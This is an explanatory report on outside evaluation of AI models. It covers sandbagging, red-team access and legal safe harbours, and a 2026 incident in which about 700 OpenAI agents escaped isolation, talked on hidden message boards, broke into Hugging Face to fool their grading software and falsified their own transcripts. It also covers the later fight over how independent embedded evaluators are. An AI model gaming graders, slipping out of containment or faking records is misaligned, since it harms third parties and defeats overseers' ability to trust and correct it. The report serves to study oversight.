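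Repeating a test does not help if the test itself is misleading. A model whose safety training makes it refuse a question may refuse whether it is asked 20 times or 200, so the evaluator does not learn what it would do if someone found a way around the refusal. Testing a version without that training would show this. Some models might also underperform on purpose, which specialists call sandbagging. To detect it, an evaluator may need to train the model further or examine its internal states.

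False alarms can also come from how evaluators score cheating. If METR had counted Sol's cheating as success, it would have reported a time horizon of more than 270 hours, which may be a huge exaggeration. The usual figure of 11.3 hours, reported alone, might have understated what the model could do when it worked honestly. To settle the matter, METR would probably need new tasks that leave less room for cheating, and evaluators with only a few weeks rarely have time to build them.

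The evidence for giving red teams deeper access comes largely from experiments on models that anyone can download. In these experiments, white-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed. It is reasonable to expect the same of closed models, but nobody has measured how many dangers the short tests of recent years overlooked. The argument about false alarms should interest developers in particular, because a mistaken warning could delay a safe product.

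### The developers' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, sets out their position in a report on third-party assessment. It argues mainly that outside assessment can complement a company's internal safety work but cannot replace it. The Forum says outsiders can check the developer's own tests, apply different methods to the same question, or supply expertise the company lacks, for instance in biological weapons.

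There are good reasons to keep internal work at the centre. A company's staff know how they built the model and can test it throughout development, whereas an outside team joins late and stays only briefly. The Frontier Model Forum points out that few outside organisations can do the work well, and that their study designs differ so much that their results are hard to compare. Repeating a developer's full set of tests takes a great deal of time and computing power, and the results still may not match because the same model can answer the same prompt differently.

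The other part of the case is security. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and only after showing that they can protect it. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider who can see word probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's size and design. A version without safety training could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack, and an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

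Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods other industries already use. An evaluator can run deep tests through an API while the model stays on the developer's servers, or read documents in a supervised room. Temporary accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record who opened which file. These measures take staff time to set up, but they do not restrict what an evaluator may conclude. Charnock and colleagues also recommend non-disclosure agreements, which can protect trade secrets but can also give the developer a legal right to block a conclusion, as in METR's agreement with OpenAI.

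"Minimum necessary" is a sensible rule if someone can say in advance what is necessary. OpenAI's reports of internal incidents mattered a good deal to METR's judgement of Sol, but a company planning to test the model's coding ability could easily have considered them irrelevant. The Frontier Model Forum leaves these choices to developers, who are to involve outsiders when and as deeply as seems likely to be most informative. It even allows sufficiently independent employees to carry out some of the open-ended assessments it describes.

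The idea that outside work complements internal work also doesn't explain what happens when the two disagree. When the Navy's testers and the Pentagon's test director reached different verdicts on the Osprey, Congress received the director's report because the law required it. An AI developer that disagrees with its outside evaluator can release the model anyway, and under some agreements it can also keep part of the disagreement private.

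### How terms of service deter outside researchers

Researchers without an agreement have none of these obligations. They also have the technical advantage of testing the product that people use, with all its filters and enforcement, whereas a contract team may have tested a version that the developer changed before release. But those safeguards can hide what the underlying model is able to do, and limits on the number of prompts can keep the researchers from collecting enough data.

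The main difficulty for researchers without permission is legal. Anyone who opens an account with an AI service agrees to its terms, which typically forbid attempts to get around the safeguards, and red teaming requires such attempts. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of researchers who want to know whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini could threaten US national security. The companies' policies did not allow them to break the models' safeguards to find out.

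A developer rarely has to sue for such terms to deter research. Suppose a doctoral student wants to test whether a chatbot will help a stalker locate a victim. She would have to send hundreds of prompts that look like a stalker's, and the company's monitoring might suspend her account halfway through. She would then be unable to finish the study or repeat it for a reviewer, and would perhaps lose a tool she uses for the rest of her work. Given that risk, she may well choose a safer topic. Stanford HAI reports that companies have suspended researchers who reported flaws.

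Researchers who look for security holes in ordinary software have better protection. Many companies promise not to take legal action against them, reporting a flaw follows established customs, and the US Department of Justice has its own safeguards for such work. In July 2023, many prominent AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. By early 2025, according to Stanford HAI, some were paying for reports of security flaws, but few did much to encourage safety research. Rewards for finding a way into a company's servers don't help a student who tests a model with prompts about stalking.

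### What a safe harbour would promise

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, under which developers would promise not to sue or ban good-faith testers. The same researchers wrote the letter and the Stanford brief, so they are advocates as well as observers. They had also reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection.

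That finding describes the position up to February 2025, not which developers offer a safe harbour now. Companies write these terms themselves and can change them at any time, so a researcher has to check each service's current terms. A policy's title is a poor guide to what it protects, because the policy may cover security flaws but not harmful answers, or rule out lawsuits but not suspensions.

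Developers can reasonably object to a safe harbour for researchers. In a company's logs, a researcher who asks for nerve agent recipes looks the same as a criminal who does, and a criminal who gets caught can claim to have been doing research. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that exposing a new way around a model's safeguards can help people who want to misuse it. A safe harbour would therefore need conditions, such as registering a study in advance or reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. But each condition gives the developer some control, and a researcher whose results embarrass the company has little protection if the company alone decides afterwards whether the study was in good faith.

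An outside body could make that decision instead. Alternatively, a legislature could write the protection into law, which would also stop a company from withdrawing it after a damaging report. Stanford HAI wants policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority.

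## The outside inquiry into OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. It ran them as agents, so each copy of a model worked on a task by itself and issued commands to a computer. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but many found a way to exchange messages. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. METR, which had tested one of those models before its release, then went to OpenAI's offices to study what the agents had done.

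### An inquiry by invitation

OpenAI did not have to allow an outside investigation. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the case to argue for stronger rules on sharing information about AI security incidents. On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents, and a day later it reached an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) announced a "third-party assessment" by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and said the assessment would inform its own technical report. METR's team had already started work when the advocacy group ARI (2026) released a letter on 30 July calling for a thorough investigation supported by independent auditors.

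The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their terms in detail. As in its earlier evaluations, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the developer's models, which it valued this time at roughly $400,000. The team needed the models to do the work and could not spend the credit on anything else, so this was a much weaker financial tie than a fee. OpenAI also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike, which assisted the company's outside lawyers.

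The agreement limited METR to seven questions. Six resembled questions in its July proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they collaborated. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself, ExploitGym, had contributed to the misbehaviour, but the agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

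OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry could cover. It chose 26 June as the start because a model first gained administrator access to an internal system that day, and 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Those limits are sensible for a study of the attack, but agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. METR could not investigate either, or examine the company's safeguards, response or planned repairs.

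### From two days to six

OpenAI and METR had planned two days on site. The team began on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. It asked for more and received about 200, plus the full contents of the agents' main message board, which arrived late on the last day. In its first draft, METR told OpenAI that it could not draw confident conclusions because it did not know how complete the data were.

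On 3 August METR sent OpenAI a list of data that would settle the matter, and offered to continue without the data if it could tell readers what was missing. OpenAI chose that option, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the data. It invited METR's team back on 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had put together the existing set of transcripts, which OpenAI's staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

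The team could measure the gap by comparing two records of the same events, the transcripts and the message board. Agents wrote every message on the board, so a message that matched no agent in the transcripts showed that the transcripts were incomplete. METR tried to trace 100 random messages, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and matched only three of those 15 to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI later matched six, then checked about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, but the larger sample confirmed that most of the evidence was missing.

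OpenAI responded by collecting a fuller set and inviting the team back for 15 and 16 August.

| Visit | Transcripts | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 280 | Not known at the time |
| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | About 30% of messages about the attack |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of activity on the main message board |

This time OpenAI had used a simple search for every agent that touched the message board, similar to one METR had proposed. The team again traced 100 messages and linked 99 to agents in the set. METR concluded that these agents accounted for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is slightly too confident if it rests on the sample alone, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%. Many transcripts were also missing short stretches, which explains the lower figure in the table.

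On the last visit the team discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent appeared to run one command when it had run another, or the result shown was false. All the cases the team found were small, obvious tests of the technique. The team had already searched the earlier set of 285 transcripts for deception. If that set had contained the same proportion, about 21 of its transcripts would have had such entries, so the extra days may have contributed as much to the discovery as the extra data did.

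Six days was still little time for so much material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the team had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the incident, suggested that the first Sol agent might have made the incident sound too serious.

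METR caught no analysis agent lying but was not confident it would have noticed. It ran 12 automated searches across the whole set and had no time to read much of the analysis from three of them, including the one on how agents evaded security checks. OpenAI helped by raising the team's processing limit tenfold between the first visit and the last. METR considered an inquiry without AI help completely infeasible in the time available, but with more time, its staff could have checked more of the work themselves.

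### What OpenAI removed and what METR rewrote

The agreement guaranteed that METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI sent comments on successive drafts on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August, and both organisations published on 26 August.

OpenAI said it made the redactions to protect intellectual property. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The team paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with brackets. OpenAI also removed some background on how it trained and used the main model, some figures, parts of some agents' names, and the method for estimating how much activity disappeared when the agents' computers reset.

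METR states on the first page of its report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. This assurance is valuable because it means OpenAI made no unmarked removals that would have changed the result. It depends on METR's honesty, but METR was in a position to know, having seen both the original material and the final text.

However, the assurance covers only what OpenAI removed. METR also made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. An editor can move a finding from the opening page to a footnote, or replace "attacked" with "accessed", without deleting any information. METR did not publish a list of its changes, so readers cannot tell whether they played down findings or only made a long, hurried draft easier to follow. Some of OpenAI's feedback was clearly useful, such as its larger test of how complete the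 transcripts were.

METR could instead have printed OpenAI's objections about emphasis in an appendix, as the Pentagon's test director does with the armed services' comments. It could still have let OpenAI remove trade secrets from the report and the appendix.

### Restraint in the hope of another invitation

METR's investigators wrote in a footnote that they had been aware their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They said this concern had "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They added that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

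METR had earlier shown similar restraint in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which several leading developers gave it access to their internal models and private information. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, though it again stood by its conclusions. Yet a lawmaker or a large customer might well want to know which company performed worst.

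There is a serious case for this kind of restraint. Suppose a blunt report would reveal ten important facts but lead the developer never to invite the evaluator back, while a gentler report would reveal eight and lead to two more inquiries that each revealed another eight. The public would learn 24 facts from the gentler approach and ten from the blunt one. An evaluator that wants to inform the public over several years could reasonably choose to be gentle.

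But the calculation gives every fact equal weight, and an evaluator worried about being invited back is most likely to soften the facts that embarrass the developer. The evaluator also has to guess how the developer would react, and may hold back more than it needs to. Developers can learn to expect gentle treatment, and the pressure on evaluators to provide it may grow when developers have others to choose from. OpenAI, for example, has since made agreements with four outside assessors.

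Disclosure helps because it tells readers which way the bias probably runs. The team had a reason to soften its criticisms, so readers can give those extra weight and be more careful with anything reassuring. The finding that agents falsified records therefore deserves a good deal of trust, while more caution is needed with the finding that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. METR itself advised this caution because its searches could have missed stronger cases.

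Still, disclosure does not solve the problem. Readers can judge whether $400,000 of free computing is likely to sway three researchers, but they cannot judge the effect of decisions that METR has not described, because they don't know which passages it softened or by how much. Outsiders cannot see a finding that the evaluator holds back, just as they cannot see one that the developer blocks. METR could reduce the uncertainty by listing its main judgement calls, or by giving an unedited copy to a body that both sides trust. It would still have a motive to soften its findings as long as it needed an invitation to investigate the next incident.

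### The access METR had asked for

METR's proposal of 28 July is a good standard for judging what it later received, because METR wrote it before it had an agreement to defend. METR wanted developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out the access METR thought these researchers would need.

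| What METR proposed | What its team had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol but not to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents had worked | Nearly complete transcripts for the agreed dates, on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
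| Automated searches of training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| For a still deeper inquiry, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None, for the same reason |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, and four weeks from agreement to publication |

The most serious gap was that the team could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI told the team that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but transcripts show only how the agents behaved in the conditions they met. Someone would need to run the model again under different conditions to find out whether a clearer instruction would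 have stopped the agents, or whether they would have done something worse given the chance.

According to The Decoder, METR had accepted that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. The August investigation fits that description, and its seven questions were a sensible place to start. A full investigation would also have examined whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would address the causes, questions that OpenAI answered itself.

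### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI called METR's work an "independent investigation" in its companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By then, OpenAI had seen several of METR's drafts and had drawn partly on METR's work for its own report. METR saw none of OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside METR's scope. Both reports also relied on OpenAI's records. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide.

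Both reports found that the internal model did most of the damage and that GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. They also agree that tasks the agents could not solve drove much of the behaviour. OpenAI had better figures for this. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. Both reports also found that the agents mainly tried to conceal things from the software that graded them, and seldom from people.

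METR mainly added figures for the scale of the collaboration. It counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. OpenAI's post describes a "swarm" but does not give the number of agents. METR also looked for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had considered it.

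The reports differ in emphasis on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI mainly describes agents looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that most of them wanted to learn how the grading software worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed that the software would also check how they had got them. OpenAI also describes this mistake, so the disagreement is only partial. It still matters because a developer can deal with stolen answers by protecting them better, but that would not stop agents that already have the answers and want to deceive the grader.

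OpenAI and METR conflict more sharply over the falsified records. OpenAI wrote that none of the agents' attempts it had observed to manipulate records of their commands had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had given it, and guessed that a grader reading transcripts would have used the same kind of transcript. OpenAI may have been referring to a separate log. It may also have meant that agents never managed to rewrite earlier entries, which would fit METR's findings. If METR had seen the sentence before publication, it could have asked OpenAI which it meant.

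OpenAI itself disclosed the most damaging facts about its own conduct. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signals. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

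METR's agreement did not allow it to examine why OpenAI had failed to act on those warnings, so the public has only OpenAI's account. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September.

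## The 2026 dispute over terms for evaluators inside AI companies

On 12 September 2026, 17 days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same promise that day. Neither company had settled what these embedded evaluators could see or publish. Over the next few weeks the companies and the evaluators negotiated those terms, while critics asked whether the evaluators were independent enough.

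### What the companies promised

Amodei made his pledge in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower development of the most advanced models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Amodei also wrote that they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", Reuters later reported.

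Employee-like access would be a large change. In August, METR needed three visits to get nearly complete transcripts from OpenAI because the company's staff decided what to collect. An evaluator with an employee's access can search for evidence without first knowing that it exists and asking for it.

A few days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence" and control their own findings. It also said that the two sides should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and that companies could protect sensitive information. Fixing the scope in advance is hard to reconcile with employee-like access, because an employee who notices something odd can usually look into it, while an evaluator would have to renegotiate the scope first. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements OpenAI signed in November fell short of Altman's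 pledge.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. It includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator but does not specify how the reviews should work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists the questions that were still open: who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would have and whom they would report to.

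### The evaluators' letter

The evaluators had published their own answers on 18 September in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems. More than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed it when it appeared, and more than 200 had by mid-October. Some signatories worked for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which might expect to supply the embedded evaluators. They signed in a personal capacity, but their employers stood to benefit if companies accepted the letter's terms.

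The letter sets five conditions for an evaluator to count as independent. The evaluator must have full editorial control and must disclose and mitigate its conflicts of interest. No company that builds the most advanced models may own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on what it finds. The signatories did not object to a developer paying for an evaluation on these terms.

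Companies should also embed several evaluators with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. This would give readers something like the two verdicts Congress had on the Osprey.

The condition on transparency covers the evaluators' methods, findings, access and terms. Evaluators should be able to communicate with the company's board promptly and unfiltered, and to publish their evidence. The company could redact that evidence only within a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

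The signatories also want evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions to keep their funding and be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits. Finally, they want evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, such as the senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments. That includes the same systems, data, tools and offices, and private conversations with relevant staff, but not customers' sensitive data.

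David Duvenaud, a signatory who used to lead a team evaluating alignment at Anthropic, told Vennavally-Rao that companies should not be "grading their own homework" (*Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, 2026). He also said that evaluators must not be "politically captured", a risk that none of the five conditions directly addresses.

The conditions leave two larger gaps. Intellectual property is a permitted ground for redaction, but the letter does not specify who decides whether a company has used it properly. The companies' main argument for controlling publication was about trade secrets, so the letter leaves the hardest part of the dispute unresolved. Also, no condition requires a company to act on a finding. Access to the board helps because directors can delay a release, but they can also ignore the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*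 (30 September 2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims, which would at least make it harder for the company to call an unfavourable result irrelevant.

### AEF-1 and METR's proposal

The letter gives AEF-1, a standard from the same forum titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, as an example of how to put such conditions into practice. The standard applies to outside evaluations in general, embedded or not. METR had already used it for its *Frontier Risk Report* in May, and SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, says its own principles expand on it.

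AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. It requires that the company whose system is being tested "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. The control clause covers only the company under test, whereas the letter rules out ownership of the evaluator by any leading AI company.

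On 14 October METR proposed terms for outside assessments of alignment. It wanted developers to let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and to disclose redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR also wrote that evaluators running their own experiments on unreleased models would "ideally" have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that this access would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

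These requests match gaps in METR's access during the Hugging Face inquiry. A day after the proposal, Anthropic announced that METR staff were working inside the company with employee-like access. In November, OpenAI agreed to terms with METR that it described as "less expansive" than the proposal.

### Control over publication

In the week of METR's proposal, Reuters published the first detailed account of the negotiations. Two people familiar with them said that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. That was 23 days after Amodei had promised the opposite. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

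Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate and established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

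Reuters' sources were anonymous, and people close to the evaluators would have had a reason to put public pressure on the companies. But neither company's reply is a complete denial. Anthropic's right to approve reports by new evaluators gives it editorial control over those evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text, but a company can also shape a report by blocking publication of the evidence for one of the report's conclusions. Reuters had seen a contract of a kind the companies already used with some evaluators, which could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without consent. The contract confirms that companies held this narrower power, but it does not show that either company had asked to control findings.

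Anthropic has a reasonable case for caution with newcomers, who may not realise which details are sensitive. A right to redact would deal with that risk just as well as a right of approval, which also covers the conclusions and applies when an evaluator is most eager to make a good impression.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had also set a recent precedent for companies giving up editorial control. METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but they "had no editorial control". Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore accepted the principle by May, but they may have become more cautious because an embedded evaluator sees much more than METR did then.

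Redactions remain difficult even if a company gives up any say over conclusions. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments. For example, an evaluator might find that a model cheats because of the way its developer rewards it for finishing tasks quickly. That reward method could be a valuable trade secret. If the company redacts it, readers learn that the model cheats but cannot judge whether the proposed fix will work or whether a rival's model is likely to have the same fault.

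### Secrets that evaluators could carry to rivals

According to Reuters' sources, the companies worried that evaluators working inside them could take proprietary information to competitors. This concern is serious because the companies compete on training methods, and even a list of failed experiments could save a rival months of work. Even an honest evaluator could reveal such information by accident. Someone who has seen one company abandon an approach may find it hard not to react when a second company describes the same plan, and a leak would be hard to prove afterwards. Both companies were also seeking very high valuations in possible stock market listings.

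In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It presents evaluators as the solution, since they can see this material and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

However, editorial control does little to stop evaluators from carrying secrets between companies. Removing a training method from a report keeps it from the public, but the evaluator still knows it. Rules about where evaluators may work address this risk more directly. One of Reuters' sources said the parties had discussed a rule that would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

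The effect of this rule, which was meant to protect trade secrets, depends on whether it applies to people or to organisations. If it applies to people, METR could send six researchers to one developer and a different six to another, and tell the two teams not to discuss their work. METR would lose some expertise, because nobody could directly compare the two companies, but the loss would be modest. If it applies to organisations, METR would have to choose one developer. That would make it less independent, because all its embedded work would depend on a company that could end the work by withdrawing its invitation. METR later reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies do not seem to have insisted on this stricter version.

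The parties also discussed having company employees observe the evaluators. An observer might notice someone copying files, but would also learn which leads the evaluators were following. Having an observer in interviews would make staff less likely to speak freely, and would conflict with both METR's request for private interviews and the letter's condition on one-on-one conversations. Automatic logs of the files evaluators open would protect the company's secrets about as well without discouraging staff from talking.

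Staff may have other reasons to be careful. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors. The public evidence doesn't settle why the company fired them, but the letter would not have protected them in either case, because its condition on retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them.

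### Who pays the evaluators

By August, donors had promised METR roughly $71 million, which it plans to spend on projects including risk assessments, incident investigations and tests of the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) lists the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts among its donors. Other donors are organisations connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into the dangers of AI. METR refuses payment from the companies it evaluates and says it also takes no money from their employees.

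With that much money, METR can withstand losing a developer's goodwill, which a small firm with one large client can't. The money is less help in hiring experts. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had been struggling to hire enough researchers.

In September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first named embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. According to Tom's Guide, the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership they had announced in December 2025, and each expected to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

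The joint business group appears to breach the letter's conditions, though the payment alone would not. If Faculty publishes a harsh report, Accenture risks a partnership that may be worth far more than the evaluation fee. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. He may well intend to be strict, but Accenture's other managers also have a stake in the partnership, and outsiders cannot see whether they pressure Faculty.

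Charitable funding avoids this difficulty but may not last. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". Donors can support a few organisations for several years, but they can stop, and no customer or law obliges anyone to replace their funding.

### Staff who move between companies and evaluators

Many evaluators used to work for the companies they now test, though this does not necessarily make them sympathetic to those companies. Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and other METR staff came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 because she thought a neutral outside organisation should be developing evaluations, and that she considered herself one of the company's most openly critical employees.

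Joe Bak-Coleman, who studies ties between the AI industry and academic research, examined the forum's 12 member organisations in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He describes a wider pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, one of the groups he discusses, had been a policy adviser at OpenAI and had run the AI programme at a charity linked to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if evaluators of BP and Shell had the same connections to those companies.

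Bak-Coleman expected defenders to reply that some of the billionaires have transferred their shares to charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their views. These replies have some force, since a donor who has given away shares no longer gets richer when their price rises. But a charity that still holds the shares then has more to give away, so the evaluators it funds may still benefit indirectly from the company's success. Bak-Coleman answers that he is criticising the structure and how the public will see it, and that individual motives are irrelevant.

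It is less clear which way this structure would bias a report. Donors who own AI shares might prefer reassuring findings, but many of them also give because AI seems dangerous to them, which might make them prefer alarming ones. Bak-Coleman's map of connections establishes that evaluators and companies share funders and staff, but not that this changed the result of any evaluation.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

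People involved in the forum responded to Bak-Coleman's post by pointing him to AEF-1. He replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) that the standard is full of loopholes and ignores decades of research on conflicts of interest in fields such as medicine. To illustrate the loopholes, he describes a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and founds an evaluator with money from the charity of their father, who has also invested in the AI company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says that no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

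His criticism about employment is correct as it applies to the checklist. The question he quotes is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so someone who left the company a week earlier or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

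Bak-Coleman gives three examples. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention the earlier job. An OpenAI consultant who had contributed to the company's public document on GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model. METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic included somebody who was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's source for the last example is METR's own published disclosures, so METR had told readers about the talks even though it could answer no to the question about simultaneous work.

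That case suggests a partial defence of AEF-1, which also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts "relevant to the evaluation". A job offer from the company under test is plainly relevant, so an honest evaluator would report it without being asked specifically. But evaluators decide for themselves what is relevant, and those who want to hide something are the most likely to decide that it isn't. METR's internal policy has a good test for such decisions, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. However, METR's own staff apply the test, and they may think better of their colleagues than an outsider would.

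Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not forbid a competitor of the company being tested from controlling an evaluator. He cites Goodfire, an AI research company that received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and became one of OpenAI's assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not rule it out as an assessor. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The possible bias in this case is against OpenAI, since Anthropic could gain from a harsh report on it.

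His complaint about donors is that they can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The clauses he quotes concern control by the tested company, competitors' stakes and the evaluation staff's own jobs, so they wouldn't necessarily reveal a donor's shares. The general requirement might cover a large holding that the evaluator knows about, but evaluators often don't know what their donors own.

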